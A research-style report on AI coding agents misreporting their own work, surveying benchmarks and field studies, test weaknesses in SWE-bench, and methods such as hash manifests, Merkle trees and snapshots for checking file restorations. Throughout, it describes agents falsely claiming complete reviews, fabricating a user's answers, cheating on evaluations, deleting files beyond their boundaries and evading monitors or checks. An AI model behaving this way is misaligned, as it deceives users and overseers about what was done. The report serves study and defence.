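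The share of false claims is much higher here than on tau2-bench. If all 366 complete reviews claimed to be complete, 409 of 775 such claims (53%) were false, compared with 7% in Advani's data. The two studies used different models and kinds of task, so the gap does not mean that agents have become less honest. Changing a booking takes a few actions, whereas reading every file in a large folder is long and repetitive, and an agent can write a plausible report after reading half the files. Checking 1,000 restored files one by one is more like reading the folder.

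Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each scenario to see whether skipping files affected the reviews. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but they at least told the user that the review was unfinished. Whether agents caught a defect depended mainly on whether they had read the relevant code. They reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they had not.

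In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the share of runs in which agents opened every file. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the final report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This fits the concern that a main agent may pass on a subagent's summary without seeing the evidence for it.

Training against one kind of false report may not prevent others, because admitting that a file does not exist seems to be a different habit from admitting that one did not open it. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* suggests that such measures explain GPT-5's good results on nonexistent files. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

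The rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. On the other hand, the rule for counting a file as read is lenient, so some reviews counted as complete were shallow. In 18% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it covered less than half of the lines. The study predates newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

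### Tests that pass wrong work

All these measurements assume that the benchmark correctly determines whether the work was done. This is less certain for programming tasks. SWE-bench, the best-known bug-fixing benchmark, gives an agent a real bug report and the project's code, and the agent produces a patch, a set of changes to the code. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 of these tasks that OpenAI curated. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that both versions run only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the bug themselves. If those tests pass, the patch counts as correct, even if it breaks something that other tests would have caught.

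The paper illustrates this with a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. The program should raise an error in a certain situation. It does so correctly with the developers' patch but not with an AI-generated one, which still passes.

Several groups have since measured how many wrong patches pass the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that strengthens the tests by covering code the existing ones never run, then generating plausible but wrong patches and writing tests that reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%. The patches came from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified, and all 30 changed rank, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026).

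*SWE-Proof* (2026) gives a higher figure. For each agent patch that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, an automated auditor tried to write a new test that the developers' patch would pass and the agent's would fail. It succeeded for 26.8% of them. This method treats the developers' patch as the definition of correct behaviour, so some of the failing patches may be legitimate alternatives that differ only in details the bug report left open.

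Tests that are too strict are also a problem. The SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 for which their own new tests were tied to details of the developers' patch, so they had to revise or remove those tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a project to correct another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The project gathered 119 publicly reported problem tasks out of 731 and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests demanded particular wording, ordering or other behaviour that the task had never specified. OpenAI found similar faults when it audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It had picked tasks on which models gave inconsistent results, so the audit does not show how common the faults are overall.

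The measured rate of false success will be too low if the tests are too weak to catch an agent's false claim to have fixed a bug, and too high if they are so strict that they reject correct fixes. With an error rate of 20% or more among the passing patches, a researcher who used the original tests to measure false success in coding agents would miss many false claims. Even perfect tests would not show whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch, because maintainers also care about readability and future upkeep.

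Much of this difficulty disappears when the task is to restore files exactly. A deleted file has only one correct version, so comparing the restored file with a baseline covers every byte, whereas a bug can have many correct fixes and testers can only sample how a patch behaves. If no baseline exists, a checker has to rely on the program's tests, and the difficulty returns. About a fifth of the patches that passed the developers' own tests on SWE-bench Verified failed the stronger tests, so passing a general test suite is weak evidence that an agent correctly rebuilt a lost settings file.

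### Cheating and false reports

An agent can also pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST describes agents that solved evaluation tasks, including some in SWE-bench Verified, with information they were not supposed to have. NIST's reviewers confirmed each reported case by hand, but their search tool may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can recognize when an agent takes one.

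Cheating and false reporting often go together, because an agent that cheats and then presents the task as done has misdescribed its work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Asking an agent whether it restored the files is therefore a poor substitute for checking.

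Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) lists what the test covers, which is tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal's list does not include false reports, so a low cheating rate, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, does not show that a model would describe a failed restoration accurately.

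In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion crosses a boundary by itself, so the example does not establish that staying silent about it would count as cheating. The scenario also does not test restoration, since the agent does not have to bring the file back.

### What a restoration benchmark would need

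Researchers could build a restoration benchmark largely from these existing designs. They would save a baseline of a workspace, damage the workspace, ask an agent to repair it, and have a program compare the result with the baseline, as tau2-bench does with its databases. Separately, they would record what the agent claims about each part of the workspace in its closing message. OverclaimBench's categories would suit partial repairs, because an agent can claim that everything is back, not mention the missing files, or list them.

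Some tasks should be impossible because every copy of certain files has been removed beforehand. Otherwise, an agent that always reports success would look honest as long as it was competent. Other tasks should have a working recovery method that is hard to find, to catch agents that give up too early and declare the data lost, as Replit's agent did. The researchers should also publish the number of true restoration claims alongside the number of false ones. Readers need both to work out how likely a restoration claim is to be true.

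## Studies of agents in everyday use

Benchmark rates depend on tasks that researchers chose, often because agents tend to fail them. Records of ordinary work avoid this problem. Some software developers publish their sessions with coding agents, and two studies from 2026 searched these sessions for agents that misreported their own work. Companies that make agents can also search their private traffic. But nobody prepares a correct final state for ordinary work, so researchers have to judge a claim from the session record or the user's reaction.

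### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dated September 2024 to April 2026. Most of them (14,789) are chat histories that developers saved with a tool called SpecStory and put in public repositories. The other 5,785 are command-line sessions from a public dataset introduced in *SWE-chat*, whose contributors agreed to publish their session logs. About 60% of all sessions took place in code editors and the rest on the command line.

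The researchers looked for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer then objected in the chat. They found these in two stages:

1. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and wrote a record of every such episode, with quotations as evidence. It needed the whole session because an objection in the eighth message may only make sense next to an instruction in the third. This stage produced 29,896 records.
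2. GPT-5.4 then checked whether the quotations supported each record. It rejected 46% of the records, which left 16,118.

In some of the rejected records, the developer had never objected. In others, the first stage had recorded a fault by the agent that the log could not show. More than a third of the rejected records listed a task as not done, although the agent could have done it outside the logged part of the session. Someone checking a restoration claim could make the same mistake by concluding from an incomplete log that the agent never ran a recovery command.

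Two people checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be genuine episodes (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%), which is the study's estimate of precision. They also read 30 sessions to look for missed episodes and gave the method an average of 1.77 out of 2 for coverage. The precision estimate doesn't cover the next step, in which GPT-5.4 sorted the episodes into categories. In a separate sample of 100 episodes, its labels for the type of problem matched the human labels 84% of the time.

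One of these categories is inaccurate self-reporting, in which an agent misstates the status of its own work. It applies to 22.58% of the episodes (26.66% on the command line and 20.36% in code editors). Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) are more common. An episode can have more than one label.

In one example, a developer asked an agent to re-check a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that it had reviewed everything and that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because a database column was missing.

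The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not of sessions, and represents about 3,640 episodes. At most 18% of sessions contain one of these episodes, and fewer do if some sessions contain several.

An episode also requires an objection, so the data exclude false reports that the developer missed, or noticed and fixed without objecting. As with public complaints, this gap probably affects false reports of success more than most other problems.

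Restoration claims are probably a small part of the 3,640 episodes, because agents rarely damaged anything. Tang and colleagues found damage to a system in 1,372 episodes (8.5%) and classed only 11 of these as hard to reverse. Some of the 11 involved rewriting Git history and deleting uncommitted work. The count of 11 is approximate, because the severity labels were the least reliable in the study and matched human labels 64% of the time.

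Agents seldom corrected themselves. Of the 1,504 episodes with a resolution in the log, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% and unprompted in 3%. The study's design exaggerates this difference, because an agent that corrects itself before anyone objects does not produce an episode.

### Whether misreporting is growing

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share that involved misreporting grew. The larger share does not mean that agents misreported more often. For example, if the number of episodes per message halves and the share with a false report rises from 20% to 25%, the number of false reports per message still falls.

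The growth in the share was statistically significant for all sessions together, but not for editor or command-line sessions taken separately, although the share rose in both. Command-line sessions have more misreporting and make up more of the later data than of the earlier data, so some of the growth may reflect a change in how developers use agents.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and finished tasks, while honest reporting is harder to measure and so harder to reward. This would explain why the share of coding errors fell while the share of false reports rose. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it can't be tested with session logs, which contain no information about training.

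### Overselling in 8,600 sessions

The second study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, was published by the research organization Transluce in August 2026. It used a language model as a judge to compare what agents told users with the evidence in the session record, so it does not depend on anyone noticing the problem. The judge looked for two behaviours, of which *overselling* is the relevant one here. An agent oversells if a reasonable user would conclude from its messages that things are "materially better, more complete, or more verified" than the evidence supports.

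The judge, Claude Opus 5, followed written instructions. It first collected the agent's statements about what it had done or checked, including those in code documentation. It then looked in the record for evidence about each statement, such as test results and error messages. A statement counted as overselling if the evidence contradicted it or if the agent claimed to have verified something it had never examined.

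The judge did not count a statement if the agent lacked the information to report accurately, or if it had named the specific gap ("I couldn't test the browser UI"). The judge still counted statements that came with only a general invitation to report problems, and statements that the agent later corrected.

A true statement can therefore count as overselling. In the invented example, an agent that wrote "everything has been restored" without looking at the folder would be overselling even if all 1,000 files were back. The study's overall rate includes unsupported claims as well as false ones, so it can't be compared with Advani's rate of false success, which counted only failed tasks.

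Transluce called a case severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent used a tool to ask its user 16 questions, but the tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final. The user later asked where the answers had come from.

| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
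|---|---|---|---|
| Public (SWE-chat) | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Claude Fable drafted the judge's instructions, and the researchers rewrote them by hand after a trial on 100 random sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict, and the researchers used the disagreements to revise the instructions again. This extra check makes the 1.8% figure for severe cases (about 86 sessions) more trustworthy than the 34.7% figure. Transluce does not estimate the precision of either figure, whereas Tang and colleagues do for their episodes.

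The public rate of overselling is six times the rate in Transluce's own sessions. The tasks, models and users' habits could all contribute to the difference, and the study can't separate their effects, so there is no single rate for everyday use. Claude Opus 4.6, which is now several versions old, produced 78% of the public sessions. Rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 62%, but both extremes come from fewer than 50 sessions, and developers gave different models different work.

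The judge's instructions cover some false restoration claims. They list as severe an agent that reports a deleted storage volume as a safe migration, or one that says it has cleaned up a message it already sent. These examples are illustrations, not cases the researchers found.

In the closest real example, a user asked an agent to restore lists of commands that were missing from a plugin's settings file. The agent made the edits, ran the tests that had failed and then the wider set, and accurately reported that all 256 tests passed. The report was honest, but a test that requires a list to be present does not by itself show that the list has its original entries.

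The judge probably missed some cases. Transluce found omissions harder to detect than false statements, because the judge has to check the whole record for something that is absent. Reports of partial restorations are likely to contain such omissions.

Agents may also oversell more on harder tasks than these averages indicate. The study started from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post by Ryan Greenblatt, who often gives agents long, difficult tasks with results that are hard to check. Greenblatt expects such tasks to make overselling more common and more visible than in typical use. Recovering lost data can be this kind of task, particularly if no baseline exists.

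### Shared data and volunteers

The two studies are not fully independent. SWE-chat supplied 28% of the sessions in the first study and 57% of those in the second, so its peculiarities affect both. For example, Claude models wrote about 95% of the SWE-chat responses whose model is known, according to Tang and colleagues. Both studies also rely on language models to read the sessions.

The developers in SWE-chat volunteered, and the SpecStory users chose to make their histories public. Neither group is typical of people who use agents on private company code. Volunteers may be more experienced than average and catch more false reports, or they may try riskier things, so the direction of the error is unknown.

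Pull requests offer another way to compare an agent's account with its work. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, with a written description for the people who decide whether to accept it. These reviewers can check the description against the exact change. Transluce's judge did something similar when it treated these descriptions as claims, including ticked boxes for tests that the agent had never run. Tang and colleagues cite studies that instead examine which of the agents' pull requests projects accept. Acceptance is a poor measure of whether a description is accurate, because a project can reject a change that was described accurately.

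### Figures from the companies that make the agents

OpenAI and Anthropic can see far more sessions than outside researchers, but what they publish from them is mostly about misbehaviour in general. The most detailed example is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, removed the agent's last turn from each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one. A language model simulated the tools' output, partly by running code in a rebuilt copy of the workspace.

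A monitoring program graded each new turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at this level (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither model received a level 4 flag. Flags at levels 1 and 2 were much more common, at 13.62% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

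These flags cover 11 categories of misbehaviour, so the 13.62% is only an upper limit on the low-severity misreporting that the monitor flagged. OpenAI says that flags for deception and for concealed uncertainty decreased. It mentions overclaiming success as a typical low-severity problem, but that grading fits restoration claims badly, because a false "restored" can do far more harm than a premature "done".

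The comparison between the two models may overstate how much the newer one improved. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and the same document reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, so some of the drop in flags could come from weaker detection. GPT-6 Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, and an agent may report more carefully when it suspects a test.

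Anthropic's findings from real traffic concern other kinds of behaviour. The internal monitoring section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports rare attempts to get around a block on certain websites and no long-running strategic deception. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports clear cases of cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none from the final version of that model. An agent that writes "The files are back" without checking has found nothing to cover up, so it would probably not count. The very low rate is good news about deliberate concealment, but it doesn't show how often agents make careless claims.

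The companies do measure misreporting directly in tests. OpenAI has a set of coding tasks selected to provoke false reports about things such as completed actions and verification. At the highest reasoning setting, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI warns that the rates on these tasks do not match those in real use.

Anthropic tests whether a model honestly summarizes a prepared coding session containing failures that a user would probably miss. Digital Applied (2026), in a review of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, cites dishonest summary rates of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Despite this large improvement, Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 74% of its incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, possibly because a failed test leaves an error message in the session, while a skipped file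 leaves nothing. A file missing after a recovery is more like a skipped file, unless someone runs a comparison that reports it.

### Why 2%, 23% and 80% can all be correct

Studies so far have found misreporting rates from about 2% to about 80%. Much of the difference arises because the studies use different denominators.

| Study | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 1.8% severe overselling | All public sessions judged |
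| Transluce | 34.7% overselling of any kind | All public sessions judged |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% misreporting | Episodes in which a developer objected |
| Advani | 36% false success | Failed customer service tasks |
| Smyth and colleagues | 80% false or silent about the gap | Reviews that left files unread |

Suppose developers run 1,000 sessions. In 100 of them the agent leaves part of the job undone, and in 80 of those its report is misleading. Twenty of the misleading reports have severe consequences. Across all 1,000 sessions, developers object 200 times to problems of any kind, and 46 of these objections concern a misleading report.

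Three researchers could then correctly report different percentages from the same 1,000 sessions. One could report that 2% of sessions contain a severe case (20 of 1,000), another that 23% of objections concern misreporting (46 of 200), and a third that agents mislead the user about 80% of unfinished jobs (80 of 100). Users would not have objected to 34 of the 80 misleading reports. The real studies also used different agents, tasks and definitions, so readers cannot convert one study's percentage into another's this way.

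For a user who has just read "everything has been restored", the figure that matters is again the share of such messages that are false. It depends on how often recoveries fail, *f*, and how often an agent reports a failed recovery as a success, *h*. If agents also report every successful recovery as a success, the share is

*f* × *h* / (*f* × *h* + 1 − *f*).

With *h* at 80%, the result is about 4% if one in twenty recoveries fails, and about 35% if two in five fail. None of these studies measured how often recoveries fail, and the rate surely varies with the damage.

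Rates across all sessions, such as the 1.8%, include many sessions in which the agent had no failure to misreport. They are a poor guide for a user who already knows that an agent has deleted something.

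## Comparing files and databases by content hash

If someone recorded a baseline before an agent deleted files, a program can compare the restored files with it. The baseline can hold each file's path and *content hash*, a short value computed from the file's bytes, instead of a second copy of the file. A list of 1,000 paths and hashes takes up roughly 100 kilobytes.

SHA-256, a common hash function, accepts any amount of data and always produces 256 bits, which programs usually display as 64 letters and digits. The same bytes give the same hash on any computer, and a small change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. NIST explains that nobody can reconstruct the original data from a hash alone, so a user can use a list of hashes to find damage but not to repair it.

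### Making and comparing a manifest

A *manifest* is a list of file paths with the content hash of each file. Checking a restoration with one takes four steps:

1. Before the agent starts work, a program goes through the folder and writes every path and hash to the manifest.
2. The user stores the manifest where the agent cannot write.
3. After the agent reports a restoration, the program hashes the files on disk again and makes a second list.
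4. The program compares the two lists path by path and sorts the paths into four groups.

Suppose the user in the invented example had made a manifest just before the deletion. The comparison would give this result:

| Group | In the manifest | On disk now | Files in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Yes | Yes, with the same hash | 980 |
| Changed | Yes | Yes, with a different hash | 5 |
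| Missing | Yes | No | 15 |
| Extra | No | Yes | 0 |

The five changed files are the four guessed settings files and the outdated database. The user now has the paths of all 20 files that still need attention.

To find extra files, such as leftovers from the unwanted software package described earlier, the program has to list the files on disk, not just look up the paths in the manifest. A file that the agent put back in the wrong place appears twice, as missing under its old path and as extra under the new one, with the same hash both times.

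A changed hash doesn't show how much of a file differs. A settings file with one wrong character and a database with 50 missing rows both count as changed. Searching any older manifests the user has kept for the new hash can help, because a match would mean the file is an outdated copy.

Researchers already use this method to track what agents do. *Before the First Edit?* (2026), which studies whether guidance reaches coding agents before they start editing, hashed the source files immediately before and after each action and compared the hashes. It covered only Python files, which suits the study's purpose, but in the invented example the same rule would leave out the database and probably the settings files.

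The manifest needs to be stored where the agent can't change or delete it, because a coding agent usually has the same file access as its user. An agent that deletes the project folder also deletes any manifest inside it, and another folder on the same machine is not much safer. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a system that replays recorded runs and compares the result with a stored final state. Someone who can edit both the record and the stored state can make them agree. Even an agent that isn't hostile may find that the check fails, regenerate the manifest from the restored files so that it passes, and then truthfully report that every file matches.

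Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, tested how a check's result depends on who holds the reference. Their program checked a run against a configuration that specified which actions were allowed. When the program took this configuration from the component it was checking, the researchers could tamper with the component so that the check accepted a forbidden action. When the calling program had kept its own copy from before the run, the check rejected the same action, but only after the action had taken effect.

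The manifest can itself be sensitive. Someone who has the SHA-256 hash of a file that contains only a short password can find the password by hashing guesses until one matches, even though the hash can't be reversed directly. Some of the 19 ignored files in the example hold passwords, so the user shouldn't publish their hashes.

### Reducing the manifest to one hash

With a Merkle tree, a user needs to protect only a single hash. To build one, a program joins the hashes of two files and hashes the result, then does the same for every other pair. This turns 1,000 hashes into 500. It repeats the step until one hash, the *root*, is left, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 files. For four files with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, and with *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining, the root is

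*H*( *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄) ).

A change in any file changes every hash above it, up to the root hash. If the root hash after the restoration equals the one from before the damage, all the files match.

If the roots differ, the program compares the two hashes directly below them. When one of these matches, every file under it matches too, so the program skips that part of the tree. It then repeats the comparison below any hash that doesn't match. Finding one mismatched file among 1,000 takes ten steps of two comparisons each, or about 20 comparisons instead of 1,000. If many mismatched files are spread across the tree, the program has to follow more branches and make more comparisons.

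The program still has to read every restored file to build the new tree. On a single machine, comparing 1,000 hashes takes almost no time, so a plain manifest is enough. Merkle trees save more when two machines compare large collections over a network, because the machines exchange only the hashes on the branches that differ. They also make storage easier, because the user can send the 64-character root to a colleague and leave the rest of the tree where the agent can edit it. If an entry is altered, the root recomputed from the tree will no longer match the colleague's copy.

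If the program pairs files by their position in a list, one missing file moves all the later ones up a place, and most of the pairs look different. A tree that follows the folder structure avoids this. The program computes each folder's hash from the names and hashes of the items in it, as Git does, so a missing file changes only the hashes of the folders that contained it.

### Why a spot check is weak

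Without a program to compare hashes, a user might open a few dozen files and conclude that the rest are fine. Suppose the user chooses *n* files at random from a list of the *N* original paths, and *K* of the *N* are missing or wrong. The probability that the sample contains none of the bad ones is

*P* = C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The numerator counts the samples made up only of good files, and the denominator counts all possible samples.

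In the example, *N* is 1,000, *K* is 20 and *n* is 50, which gives *P* ≈ 0.35. A user who carefully checks 50 files has about a 35% chance of finding nothing wrong. As a rough check, each bad file has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, and 0.95 to the power of 20 is about 0.36.

The user would need to check about 138 files to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 bad files. If only one file were bad, the user would need to check 950.

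The odds are worse if the user picks from the files now on disk, because a missing file can't be in the sample. Five of the 985 files on disk are wrong, so a sample of 50 misses all five about 77% of the time.

Random sampling also doesn't use what the user may know about the damage. All 20 bad files are outside Git, so a user who checked only untracked files would find a problem almost at once. But hashing everything is easier, since an ordinary laptop can hash hundreds of megabytes per second. Sampling makes more sense for checks that need a person's judgement, such as whether the values in a rebuilt settings file are plausible.

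### Can two different files have the same hash?

There are more possible files than possible hashes, so some different files must share one. This is a *collision*. Among *m* files there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair of different files has a chance of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ of sharing a SHA-256 hash. For a million files, the chance of any accidental collision is therefore about

5 × 10¹¹ / 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

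The risk is even lower in a restoration check, which compares each file only with its own earlier hash. If all million files had changed, the chance that any would pass by accident would be about 9 × 10⁻⁷². A faulty disk or a bug in the checking program is far more likely to cause a wrong result.

SHA-1, an older hash function, produces 160-bit hashes. The chance of an accidental collision is also negligible, at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a million files, but people can now create collisions on purpose. Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) dates the theoretical attack to 2005 and the first practical one to 2017. NIST plans to end its remaining uses of SHA-1 for protecting data by 31 December 2030. In its policy on hash functions, NIST encourages designers to use at least SHA-256 where different systems have to work together.

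The practical attacks on SHA-1 produce two new files with the same hash, but they don't allow an attacker to match a file that someone else has already written. To defeat a manifest this way, an attacker would have to put one file of the pair in the folder before the user makes the manifest, then swap in the other later. An agent that deletes a folder by mistake won't do this, but one working for an attacker could, because it writes many of the project's files. SHA-256 takes little extra computation, so there is no good reason to use SHA-1 in a new manifest.

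In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery doesn't appear to affect SHA-256. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes the list of algorithms that the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for, and all of them are methods for exchanging keys or signing data, not hash functions. Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought, but these curves are unrelated to SHA-256 despite the shared number. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken or weakened. The news matters mainly to users who protect a manifest with a digital signature, since many signatures rely on these curves. A manifest stored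 on a machine that the agent can't reach doesn't need a signature to protect it from the agent.

### What a match does not cover

The baseline hashes must be made before the damage. If the agent first hashes the files after deleting and rebuilding the folder, those hashes can show only that nothing has changed since the rebuild. In the invented example, the 20 files outside Git have no baseline unless someone made a manifest in advance. The manifest also has to be recent, because the program will list every legitimate edit since it was made as a change.

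A hash of a file's contents doesn't cover the file's permissions, timestamps or, on most systems, name. Many hashing programs follow symbolic links, which point to other files. If an agent replaces a link with a copy of the file it pointed to, the hash stays the same, but later edits to the original won't appear in the copy.

Putting all this information into the hash would cause false alarms, because some of it changes whenever a program reads or copies a file. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes the same problem in records of how AI systems were trained. Hashes that covered incidental details differed even between equivalent training runs, and hashing only the fields that mattered solved this. For files, it's better to record permissions and link targets in separate columns of the manifest. The user can then see when a script has the right contents but the wrong permissions.

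A match also doesn't show that the baseline was correct. Zhang and Liu had a language model rewrite approved documents so that each one lost a required element, such as a heading or a citation. One of their two recovery procedures always restored the latest saved version, which was the faulty one. In all 20 runs, the restored file matched its SHA-256 hash. Zhang and Liu set up the cases to produce this result, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But a user would also get a match if their settings file already contained an error when the program made the manifest.

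A file can also change after the check but before someone uses it. The agent may still be running, or a syncing service may replace the file with an older copy. Waghmare and Sufi had other writers make their changes one at a time, so their experiments do not cover changes that arrive between a check and a rollback. A careful user would stop the agent and any other program that writes to the folder before checking. For a critical file, the program that needs it can load the contents into memory, hash them there and use that same copy.

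### Why databases need a different comparison

A database file can differ in its bytes and still hold the right data. SQLite divides its file into fixed-size blocks called pages. Deleting rows leaves free space that later rows may fill, so the layout depends on the order in which rows were added and deleted. If an agent rebuilds the database from an export, SQLite writes the rows into fresh pages, and the new file will usually have a different hash even if every row is correct. Page size and text encoding can also differ, and SQLite (2016) lists both among the details its dbhash tool ignores.

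Hashes can also match when data is missing. In one common mode, SQLite keeps the newest changes in a separate log file and merges them into the main file later, so a program that hashes only the main file may not detect that recent rows are gone. In the invented example, the manifest correctly lists the database as changed, but the user can't tell from the hash whether any data is missing.

The simplest way to check a restored database is to count its rows. If the user had noted 1,240 rows before the deletion, a count of 1,190 would prove that the restoration is incomplete. A count of 1,240 would be much weaker evidence that it is complete, because the count would also match if the agent had invented 50 rows to fill the gap, or had restored a backup with the right number of rows but old values in them.

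Hashing an ordered export covers the values too. A program reads the rows of each table in a fixed order, such as by customer number, writes them out as text in a fixed format and hashes the text. It has to request the order explicitly, because the database may otherwise return the same rows in a different order each time. The format must distinguish an empty text from a missing value, and write dates and decimals the same way every time. For nested records, such as JSON, the program must also sort the field names before hashing, because two programs can write the same fields in different orders.

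The export should include the table definitions as well as the rows, because a restored table can hold the right data but lack a rule that prevents duplicate entries. Deciding what to compare isn't always simple, since an exact comparison of the structure can report differences that most users would not care about. For example, when Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatic numbering and then deleted it, SQLite left an empty internal table behind.

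Hashing each table separately shows the user which table is wrong. SQLite's dbhash can do this, since it has options to hash only chosen tables, only the structure, or only the content. It uses SHA-1, which is good enough to detect accidental differences but not deliberate ones.

To find the individual rows, a user who has a full copy of the original can run SQLite's sqldiff, which pairs up the rows of two databases and can count the differences in each table. Suppose that, besides the 50 missing rows, the old backup has outdated versions of 30 others. A row count would show a shortfall of 50, while sqldiff would find 80 differences. A user with a full copy could also restore the database from it directly. A list of row numbers with a hash of each row takes less space than a full copy. It can't bring any data back, but the user can use it to find every missing or outdated row and then look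 for the contents elsewhere, such as in emails or payment records.

The baseline for a database that people use all day is out of date within minutes. A checker can limit the comparison to tables that rarely change, or to rows that nobody should have edited since the baseline, such as last month's invoices. For newer rows, the checker needs a later copy or a record of the changes.

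## Snapshots and restore points

A manifest can show which files are wrong, but it can't repair them. A *snapshot*, a saved copy of some state at one moment, can do both. A user can return the files to it, which is called a *rollback*, and can also check the result against it. Both uses are limited to what the snapshot covers, and in most products for AI agents it covers less than a user might expect.

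### How programs make snapshots

The simplest snapshot is a plain copy of a folder. It is easy to inspect, but each copy takes as much space as the original. Copying also takes time. If a program writes to the folder while it is being copied, the copy may contain one file from before a change and another from after it, a combination that never existed on the disk.

A *copy-on-write* filesystem, such as ZFS or Btrfs, avoids most of this. It stores files as blocks of data, with an index of which blocks belong to which file. To make a snapshot, it keeps the current index and stops reusing the blocks listed there. When a program later changes a file, the filesystem writes the new data to new blocks. The snapshot is ready almost at once, and only later changes take up extra space. If 10 megabytes change between one snapshot and the next, twenty snapshots of the same folder take about 2.2 gigabytes.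 To roll back, the filesystem returns to the old index.

Zhong and colleagues point out some drawbacks for work with agents. Users have to move their data to a disk with the right format and choose in advance which folders to cover. Rolling back a whole filesystem may also discard the user's unrelated changes.

Neither method saves running programs, which may hold data in memory that they haven't written to disk. CRIU, a Linux tool, saves a group of running processes with their memory, open files and network connections, and can later resume them from the same point. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses CRIU on containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and processes. It first freezes everything in the container so that the saved memory and files come from the same moment.

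Databases often change too fast for occasional snapshots. *Point-in-time recovery* starts from a full backup and replays a log of every later change, up to a moment the user chooses. Larger systems such as PostgreSQL have this feature built in, but SQLite does not. If the invented project had used one of those larger systems, with the log on another machine, the user could have started from the old backup with 1,190 rows and replayed the changes up to the minute before the deletion, recovering all 1,240. This only works if the log has no gaps. If an agent deleted rows with a database command, the log also contains that command, so the user has to stop the replay just before it.

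### Using one snapshot for repair and for checking

Docker's *Snapshots* describes an agent that records the working folder as it runs. The user can see which files the agent touched in a given turn, undo the latest change or return to an earlier point. A snapshot is a more informative baseline than a manifest because it contains the files' old contents, so the user can see how a file changed, not just whether it did.

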